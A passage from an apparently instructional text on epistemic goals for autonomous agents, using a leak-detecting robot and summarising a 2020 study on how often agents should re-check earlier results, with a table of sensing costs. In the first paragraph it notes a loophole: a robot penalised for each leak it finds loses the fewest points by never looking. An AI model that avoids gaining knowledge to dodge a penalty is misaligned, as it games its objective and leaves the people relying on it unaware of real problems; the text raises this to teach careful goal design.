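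The hard goal K¬Leak would require mopping even if mopping carried a penalty of 6,000. The value-of-information rule is only as good as the designer's estimates. If the true penalty for leaving a leak were 10,000, the robot shouldn't leave the floor alone even after two "dry" reports. The designer must also attach the penalty to the right event. If the robot loses 100 points for each leak it *finds*, it loses the fewest points by never looking. The goal ¬KLeak has the same loophole.

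Even with perfect sensors, a robot may have to look repeatedly because the world keeps changing. Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox (2020) studied this problem in *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy*. Their simulated agent had to keep enough beacons, fires and flares working at once. Any of them could fail while the agent was elsewhere, and checking a distant one had a cost. Agents that checked only the preconditions and immediate effects of their actions usually failed because they believed they had reached the goal when they hadn't, while those that kept checking the accumulated results of their earlier actions always succeeded.

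In a second experiment, every agent had to verify the goal before stopping and carry on if it wasn't met, so all of them eventually succeeded. The researchers varied how often the agents checked their earlier results. The table shows the average amount of sensing, as a percentage of the maximum possible, in that landscape and in a block-building game.

| How often the agent checked | Landscape | Block-building |
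|---|---|---|
| after every action | 9.63 | 20.38 |
| every 2 actions | 5.12 | 11.50 |
| every 5 actions | 3.22 | 4.64 |
| every 10 actions | 4.39 | 6.13 |
| every 20 actions | 7.34 | 8.11 |
| only when it believed it had finished | 15.06 | 13.31 |

Checking every five actions required the least sensing in both. An agent that checks less often saves sensing at first, but it discovers failures late and has to verify the goal repeatedly. Dannenhauer and colleagues expect the best interval to be shorter in a world that changes faster. The agent can save sensing by checking only at intervals because the goals concern only the final state. It may not be able to do so for a goal such as K¬EverLeak, because mopping can remove the evidence of a leak between checks.
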